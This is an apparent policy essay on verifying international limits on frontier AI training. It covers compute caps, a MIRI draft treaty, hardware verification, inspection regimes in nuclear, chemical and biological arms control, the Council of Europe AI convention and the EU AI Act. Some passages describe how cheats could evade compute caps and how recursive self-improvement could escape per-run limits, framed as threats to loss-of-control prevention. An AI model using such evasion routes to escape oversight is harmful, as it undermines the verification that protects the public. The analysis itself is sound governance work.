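The highest figure measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. It is the right measure for a cheat who wants to copy last year's best model, but it may be too high for one who wants to overtake everybody. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and also finds a median of about ten, but calls this method quite unreliable because there is so little data.

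Progress may also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured efficiency gains to a few rare changes, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that pattern holds, a limit could work well for years and then suddenly be far too high. The paper also finds that efficiency gains are smaller in small training runs. That would somewhat limit how much a secret project could benefit, since it would probably be small. But the paper's experiments were themselves far smaller than anything a treaty would restrict.

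### What a cap on training misses

Training compute doesn't include the computation used to run a model afterwards. Once the 29,000 chips have finished training a model, their owner can use them to run it. If each chip could run two copies at once, which is only a rough guess, 58,000 copies could run continuously without adding to the total counted under the cap. The training records would be the same whether those copies answered patients' questions or looked for weaknesses in a power grid.

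A cap applies to each training run separately, so it might still allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do research that improves later models. A company could have its models design and test hundreds of small runs, all of them legal, and use the results to get more from the next large one.

Scher and colleagues admit that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. They were not too worried about this in August 2025, because the models of that time didn't obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much. That assumption is now harder to defend, given what the AI Security Institute told Burnham about AI speeding up AI development. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents is also growing faster than total computing power (4.6-fold in a year, compared with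 2.6-fold).

Inspectors can separate training from use to some extent. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than use does, so a treaty could allow only slow cables in data centres meant to run finished models. But someone may invent a way to train over slow cables, and limiting cable speed would not show inspectors what a model is being used for. Companies already scan requests for signs that a user is trying to make a biological weapon. International inspectors could audit that scanning, but if they read the requests, they would see the private and commercial secrets of millions of people. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a technical proposal, also concludes that checking only total training compute, or the split between training and use, is not enough.

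### A draft treaty with numbers in it

Stubb and Støre want an institution that can "enable verification", but they don't say what it would verify. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California drafted a full treaty. They believe superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone, so their treaty is meant to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using today's models.

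| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training runs up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training runs above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of models older than the treaty | Prohibited above 10²³ |
| Groups of chips equal to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in declared sites open to inspectors |
| Register of those chips | Due within 120 days, then updated every 90 days |

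Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hobbyist won't break the ban by accident, and breaking it deliberately with a permitted cluster would be slow. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run between those two totals in writing, on site, and the run could use only methods on an approved list.

The cap is very low, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. It is a hundredth of the run in the example above, so at the same speed about 290 H100s could exceed it in 100 days. Those chips would have cost roughly $9 million in 2025, which a medium-sized company could afford, and they would fit in a building that satellites could not identify. Inspectors would have to depend on sales records, police work and informers.

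The draft also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because such advances would keep shrinking the cluster needed to cheat. It describes this ban as undesirable but necessary for the rest to work, which is correct on its assumptions. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Since 1946, the American government has treated some nuclear research as secret from the moment it is created. But AI research would be harder to control, because a nuclear physicist needs special material to build anything, while a good idea about training can be written on a page.

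Read literally, the treaty would also let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would start as the only members of the executive council, which approves surprise "challenge" inspections and acts by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this flaw by leaving both powers free to spy on each other, which they would do anyway.

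No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will doesn't exist. They suggest starting with information-sharing and building up from there.

### What exists and what somebody still has to build

Some checks need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. All three have long been used, but how well they work depends on how loyal the people involved are and how convincingly they can lie.

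Baker and colleagues describe three further layers that depend on machines: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. Each should eventually be able to provide separate evidence, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to get round these layers until engineers have done much more work and friendly experts have tried hard to break what they build.

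Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. Experts who advised the UN Scientific Advisory Board on building checks into hardware gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate of two to five years for chips that can resist tampering by a state, and they knew of no significant progress since. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led by Ben Harack at Oxford, gives a more optimistic estimate. It concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would use simple purpose-built devices and repeat samples of the work in a jointly checked data centre.

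As of December 2026, the tools are still not ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a writer who says he is not an expert. He thinks that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down until the new tools let them turn the chips back on. That is a good argument for funding the tools early. The field is small, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss several of these methods.

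The plan he compares them with, *Plan A*, is a 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China in which each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could check the results. In a summary, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, which is cheap for such a rich industry. But the remaining 1 per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000, enough for five runs of the size in the example, although most of these chips are probably scattered in small lots.

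Plan A's supporters reply that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. Scher and colleagues think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They disagree because they fear different outcomes. A slow secret project is tolerable if the worst outcome is that a rival gets ahead, but it may still lead to loss of control later.

Another dispute is about what happens if a deal collapses. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose criticism appears in *Plan A*, objects that the deal would let computing power pile up like "dry tinder", ready for AI research as soon as the rules failed. Limiting the computing power itself would reduce that risk and be easier to enforce, but it would cost hospitals and businesses more.

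Some technical designs leave out the hardest part, which is finding the data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to check the work of chips that neither side trusts, but it assumes that inspectors already know where all the data centres are. The Chip Security Act, which the American Congress is considering for its own reasons, would require ways to track the location of exported chips. By autumn 2026 it had passed a House committee and was part of the Senate's defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. A treaty could use the same technology, but the Chinese government would have to trust chips that report to the American government. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied that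 the chip had them.

Better checks can also create new problems. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each extra piece of evidence may reveal something valuable, such as how a company trains its models, but hiding those details leaves doubts that the treaty's opponents will use to demand more inspection. No instrument can settle how much doubt is acceptable, and in the 1963 dispute over how many test-ban inspections to allow, neither side got its number from a seismologist.

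The essay suggests that the two countries declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. That would at least give both sides warning. Such an agreement appeals most when neither expects to win outright. A government that does expect to win would rather its rival not know what it is doing. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the related objection to Plan A that proof of compliance doesn't decide which side keeps the lead. He is right, but the two sides can't seriously bargain over the lead if neither trusts the other to keep its word. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, wants American officials to use their new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would cost very little.

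### Genetics has no equivalent of the data centre

A few people in an ordinary laboratory can edit an embryo's genes using a microscope, an incubator and reagents that thousands of other laboratories buy every week. The instructions are in published papers. An inspector of genetic work would have no large power bill to look for, and nothing comparable to 29,000 chips.

The purpose of the work can also be invisible. In 2019 a Chinese team reported that it had used CRISPR to disable the gene CCR5 in blood stem cells and given the cells to a man with HIV and leukaemia. He Jiankui had targeted the same gene in embryos. An order for the molecule that guides CRISPR to that gene would not show whether the customer planned to edit blood stem cells or embryos.

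Someone may need only knowledge to start making a pathogen. In 2017, Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. They did it openly, for vaccine research, at a cost of about $100,000. Inspectors could have counted every horsepox sample and still missed this work, because the scientists started from a published sequence. The company that made the DNA was the outsider best placed to notice, which is an argument for screening DNA orders. The difficulty of detecting such work is also one reason why inspection is much less developed for biology. The biological weapons protocol was abandoned in 2001, and there is still no plan for the AI system Trump promised.

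Heritable editing and cloning become easier to observe once someone tries to produce a child. That requires a woman willing to carry the pregnancy and a clinic that can collect eggs and transfer embryos, and the clinic's staff may tell others about the work. Many countries already license fertility clinics and inspect their records. A clinic that wants paying customers also has to make itself known to them, and inspectors can look for its advertisements.

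Once a child is born, cloning is easier to prove than gene editing. If someone claims to have cloned a person, a laboratory can compare the child's DNA with that of the supposed original, and a near-perfect match with someone years older is very hard to explain any other way. An edit that copies a common natural variant could look inherited or, because every child has a few dozen new mutations, like a chance mutation, unless investigators also tested the parents.

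Evidence of genetic engineering found after a birth comes too late to protect that child, though it can deter other doctors. No decent government would test every newborn to enforce a treaty, so investigators would need a reason to suspect a particular clinic. The family's privacy would still deserve protection.

A programme to create the engineered soldiers Putin described would be hard to keep secret, because the soldiers would take about 18 years to grow up. Even if outsiders had only a 5 per cent chance of discovering it each year, they would have about a 60 per cent chance over that time. A secret pathogen programme could finish much sooner.

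### Why nuclear and chemical inspection works as well as it does

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, hard to make and radioactive. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors track this material at over 700 declared facilities using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues, who present the system as a model for data centres.

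Chips suit this method well in some ways. They come from a few factories, can carry serial numbers and don't reproduce. The main difference is that the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while the same number of chips can train a more capable model every few months. An AI inspector's thresholds could therefore be out of date before the next annual visit.

Nuclear inspectors also had to learn from failure. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the agency inspect its declared sites during the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly in buildings near the ones they had visited. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement. Countries that accept it provide more information and let inspectors take samples in more places. States that start with a chip register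 will probably also discover secret activity that it missed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer comparison for private industry. Many factories use chemicals that could also go into weapons, so the treaty sorts these chemicals by danger and requires countries to declare any plant that handles more than a set amount. Inspectors can then visit the plant, and its owner can protect trade secrets by covering documents or equipment unrelated to the inspection. Large chemical companies in the United States supported the treaty, partly because they wanted to keep trading with its members. AI companies might accept inspectors for the same reason if a treaty kept chips from countries that refused inspections.

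Nerve gas is also easier to monitor because an army needs tonnes of it to fight with, and making that much leaves traces. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stocks under inspection. But small amounts can escape detection. In March 2018, six months after inspectors confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock, someone used the nerve agent Novichok to try to kill a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Pathogens would be even harder to control because they multiply.

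The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, and no member has ever requested one. Accusing another government is politically risky, especially if the inspectors then find nothing. If an AI treaty relied on challenge inspections, its members might not request them either, so routine visits that imply no accusation would be more useful.

Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee a response. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In October 2017, investigators from the UN and the convention's organisation concluded that Syria's government had since used sarin, a nerve gas, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria faced little penalty. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate within weeks, and the convention's members didn't suspend Syria's right to vote until April 2021.

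## Must the rules be binding, and must the strongest states take part?

A binding treaty with inspectors did not stop Syria's government from using sarin. Some supporters of international rules on AI conclude that treaties take too long for what they achieve, and prefer voluntary promises that governments can make now. Others think a promise without legal force does little when breaking it could earn billions of dollars. Supporters also disagree about whether to start without the United States and China.

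### A treaty that needs four more ratifications

The Council of Europe, which produced the Oviedo Convention and the cloning protocol, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. It was the first treaty on AI meant to be binding. The Holy See and ten countries from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate it.

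The convention deals more with human rights, democracy and the rule of law than with frontier AI. The Council of Europe (2024) text requires each party to have measures to protect privacy, prevent discrimination and make someone answerable for harm. For example, a person who loses a welfare payment because of an AI system should get enough information to contest the decision and have an authority to complain to. Governments must also provide for risk assessment, including tests before a system's first use "where appropriate", and consider whether to ban some uses.

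These duties give governments leeway. Most require a government to "adopt or maintain" measures, and an explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) confirms that existing laws can be enough. Non-binding guidance can also count, so a country could carry out this binding treaty partly by issuing advice.

The convention fully covers public bodies and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". This choice matters because private companies build frontier AI. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. The clause was a compromise with the United States, which had wanted the treaty to cover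 private companies only if a government opted in. Ævarsdóttir, who examined the draft for the Council's parliamentary assembly, urged governments to apply the principles to companies in full and hoped that peer pressure would persuade the other governments to do the same.

No party has to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is outside the convention's scope. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the security exemption applies whatever kind of organisation does the work. It can therefore cover a private contractor. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raise serious doubts about enforcement, according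 to SecurityWeek.

For people worried about loss of control, the exemption for research is the most serious gap. The convention doesn't apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, but treating a computer intrusion as a human rights case would require a creative legal argument.

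Parties must report to one another within two years of joining. Their conference can make recommendations but can't punish anyone, and a party can leave on about three months' notice.

Even so, by October 2026 only one of the convention's 21 signatories had ratified it: the EU, on 15 May. The convention takes effect a little over three months after five signatories have ratified, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council and none of its 27 countries has signed, so three of the remaining ratifications must come from the 15 Council members that have signed, such as Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine. If four more countries, including three of those members, had ratified in the first days of December, the convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

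Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Canada have signed but not ratified, although their leaders backed Stubb and Støre's call for a new institution in September. The Holy See has not signed, though Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty. These leaders could show they are serious about international rules by ratifying the ones they already have.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). A government gets credit for supporting a binding AI treaty as soon as it signs. It then has little reason to hurry to ratify, since ratifying helps create a conference that might later interpret its duties strictly. The most discouraging case is the United States, where Biden's government signed after winning the compromise on private companies and Trump is very unlikely to ask the Senate for approval.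 The other negotiators weakened the treaty to keep the United States in, and so far they have gained only its signature.

### Promises from four summits

Voluntary texts have attracted more governments in much less time. Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of AI summits, and each produced at least one declaration.

| Summit | Who endorsed a declaration | A promise on frontier AI that outsiders can check | Result |
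|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A shared scientific report | Kept |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk, ideally by the next summit | Not kept by then |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | None of substance | |
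| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None of substance | |

The clearest success is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and its earlier editions, which the countries at Bletchley commissioned. Several governments and companies also agreed there that officials should test new models before release. By the end of 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI this way, though the companies could still refuse.

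The ministers in Seoul agreed to work out when a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds. Stubb and Støre raised the same unresolved question in their call more than two years after Seoul, but they did not give a number either.

Sixteen companies, later 20, promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, define the level at which they considered a risk intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. About a dozen published a framework by the summit or soon afterwards. Outsiders can hardly judge whether a company has kept the promise to hold back a dangerous model, because each company sets its own limit and can change it.

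Governments and companies mostly kept the promises that required little of them. The number of governments endorsing the declarations nearly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the texts lost most of their verifiable content on frontier AI. Lawmakers can still build on the early declarations. The Council of Europe's negotiators drew on the Bletchley Declaration, and the EU now expects developers of the most capable models to have the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul.

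### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN has separated the work of establishing facts about AI from the debate over rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Fudan University (2026) explains that the panel turns scattered research into a factual baseline, which all 193 members can discuss with companies and academics in the dialogue. The panel's reports may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. Neither body can set rules, inspect laboratories or make companies hand over information.

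The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 that covers seven areas, including security, human rights and the economy. The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (IISD, 2026). Guterres told governments, "Do not wait", and added, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026).

Governments first met for the dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the dialogue's mandate to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and hold open discussions. The United States would not accept even this mandate. In February, it had been one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

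A panel without powers can still be useful, since negotiators who accept the same evidence have less to argue about. But the process is slow. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

People who want a binding agreement usually assume that treaties change what governments do. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they went through 24,096 records in 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Only about 82 of those studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine.

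The studies measured outcomes as different as pollution, trade and child labour. To compare them, the team divided each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The result is called a Z-statistic. If a treaty had no effect, a Z-statistic above 2 or below −2 would occur only about one time in 20.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. The team found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes, such as more child labour in the case of the UN's Convention on the Rights of the Child.

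Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to make treaties work better was enforcement, meaning the prospect of a definite penalty such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no such enforcement.

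Their evidence does not fully support their advice. A Z-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and the precision of its measurement. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 has a Z of 2, while an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05 has a Z of 4, although it is only a tenth as large. Governments also choose which treaties to join, and they may accept penalties mainly for rules they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Every UN member except the United States has joined the children's convention, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members.

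The review didn't cover voluntary declarations, so it does not show that they do better. Its findings on timing do give some support to the case for summits. Studies found the largest effects around the time of signing, small ones after ratification and none from a treaty's entry into force. Mathieu Poirier suggests in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the attention and contacts during negotiations may matter more than the law that follows. Alternatively, governments may change their policies in order to sign and then have little left to change.

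The review is a particularly poor guide to security treaties. It left out bilateral agreements, including most of the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, and would leave out a deal between Washington and Beijing. It is also hard to know how many nuclear weapons a treaty prevented. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six linked membership with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

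In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu went further than those studies by matching members of the nuclear treaty with similar countries outside it. They estimated that members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members. Some of that gap may exist because countries that never wanted a bomb had no reason to stay out. But a hidden difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the result, so it would be a mistake to dismiss security treaties because of the 2022 review. The nuclear treaty also has inspections and a real risk of sanctions, which the AI convention lacks.

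### Starting without Washington and Beijing

Trade treaties may work because a country that leaves one loses something it wants. A coalition on AI could create a similar incentive by letting companies sell advanced models to its members only if the companies accept its tests. The parties to the Montreal Protocol stopped importing ozone-depleting chemicals from countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. However, the United States and Western Europe, which made most of the chemicals, were in the protocol from the start.

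In the 2022 review, treaties negotiated by smaller groups had larger effects, which gives the coalition some further support. Poirier told Nautilus that agreements among fewer than about five countries did better than those with hundreds. One likely reason is that a large group working by consensus has to weaken its text for every objector, as happened in the talks on autonomous weapons. Another is that small groups consist of countries that already agree, in which case a coalition of the willing would mostly confirm what its members were going to do anyway.

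Members could also share the cost of testing. Few countries can afford an institute like Britain's, but Kenya and Norway could rely on Britain's tests if they had some say in what it tested and could see the full results. Companies might welcome this, since one set of tests is cheaper than 20 sets.

The most ambitious idea is for the coalition to build frontier AI itself, in a joint laboratory with inspectors inside from the beginning. Its members would then have a model that the US government couldn't switch off, and some experience of inspection to bring to later talks. But they would start far behind, because countries outside the United States and China have a combined share of only about a tenth of leading AI supercomputer power. Mistral, the strongest developer in the EU, is behind its American and Chinese competitors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit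 next week* (2026). If the laboratory did catch up, it would add another competitor to a race that its founders want to slow.

Critics of the coalition can point to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. It set limits only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. The countries that stayed bound by their limits met them, some by paying for cuts elsewhere, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. A limit on frontier AI that applied only outside the United States and China could fail in the same way, and engineers in the participating countries might move to California.

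The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* compares a future UN treaty on AI with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The comparison fits a treaty that restricts development, since France can build a warhead without consulting the countries that signed the nuclear ban. It doesn't fit a treaty that sets conditions on sales, because OpenAI in effect needs permission from the government of any country where it wants customers.

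### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act is the best available test of whether rules made without the United States and China can reach their companies. It applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission has described the Act as setting a global standard, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025). South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach to high-risk uses. The EU passed its Act in 2024, but negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

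| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine those developers |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
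| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts |

The Act's duties on general-purpose models matter most for frontier AI. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These legal duties are close to what Stubb and Støre asked companies to accept. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Commission can have a model taken off the market.

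Foreign companies have largely accepted this. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signers. The Act still binds companies that refuse the code, but they must show in another way that they comply.

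Technical standards could spread the EU's methods further. In October 2026 the EU cited its first harmonised standard under the Act, on how providers of high-risk systems should manage quality. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains that the standard is voluntary, but the EU presumes a company following it has met the corresponding duty. A company that has reorganised its work for Europe may find it easier to follow the same procedure everywhere. The standard arrived more than two months after the original deadline for the high-risk rules, which helps explain why the EU postponed them.

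The EU has less power than these rules suggest, because it also wants access to the models it regulates. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation, and in June 2026 the US government cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models for over two weeks. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, so nobody yet knows how it would act if a large penalty meant a quarrel with Trump.

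The Act also generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and bolder enforcement by the Commission wouldn't change that. A company could avoid most of the duties by keeping its most capable model out of Europe and using it only to build the next one. If the danger is recursive self-improvement inside a laboratory, the coalition's control over its own markets would apply too late to prevent it.

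### Choosing the form for the aim

Sharing information requires the least agreement. Two governments that warn each other about dangerous incidents both gain, whatever other countries do, so a coalition can begin at once. The United States might take part. According to Legal 500, American agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, and the White House told companies to disclose incidents immediately. Voluntary reports tend to come from those with little to hide, so reporting should become a legal duty once governments agree on what an incident is. The Council of Europe's convention would be a modest start, since its parties must exchange relevant information about risks that arise in research, although most of its other duties do not cover research.

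Common testing also suits a coalition, but the tests shouldn't be written into a treaty. Changing the AI convention requires every party's acceptance, and a test for frontier models may need revision within months. It would be better for specialists to write and update the tests, and for national or EU law to require companies to pass them before selling a model. If enough large markets required the same tests, they would affect American and Chinese companies even if the United States and China did not join.

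A ban on a specific act should be binding, because its members need courts that can punish people who break it. How many countries must join depends on where the harm falls. A ban on cloning children can start with a few countries, while a ban on mirror bacteria would need every country with a laboratory that could make them, including some that are not great powers. Governments should ban only what they already agree to condemn and leave the rest for later, which the UN failed to do with cloning.

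Only a limit on developing frontier AI really depends on the strongest states. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that risk is proportional to computing power and that a limit halves the risk from each country that obeys it. If every country except the United States and China obeyed, the total risk would fall by about 5 per cent. It would fall by about 42 per cent if the United States also obeyed, and by 50 per cent if China did too. No government would accept such a limit without verification and a penalty for cheating, so it would also have to be binding.

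Other governments could still prepare the treaty and have it take effect only once enough countries had joined. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's emissions in 1990. An AI treaty could use a share of computing power instead. On present estimates, a threshold above 25 per cent would require American ratification, and one above 85 per cent would require China's as well. Norway or Kenya could then ratify early without limiting its own companies until the main developers joined. The treaty might never take effect, and the 1996 ban on nuclear tests still has not, but a future American president who wanted a limit could start from an existing text.
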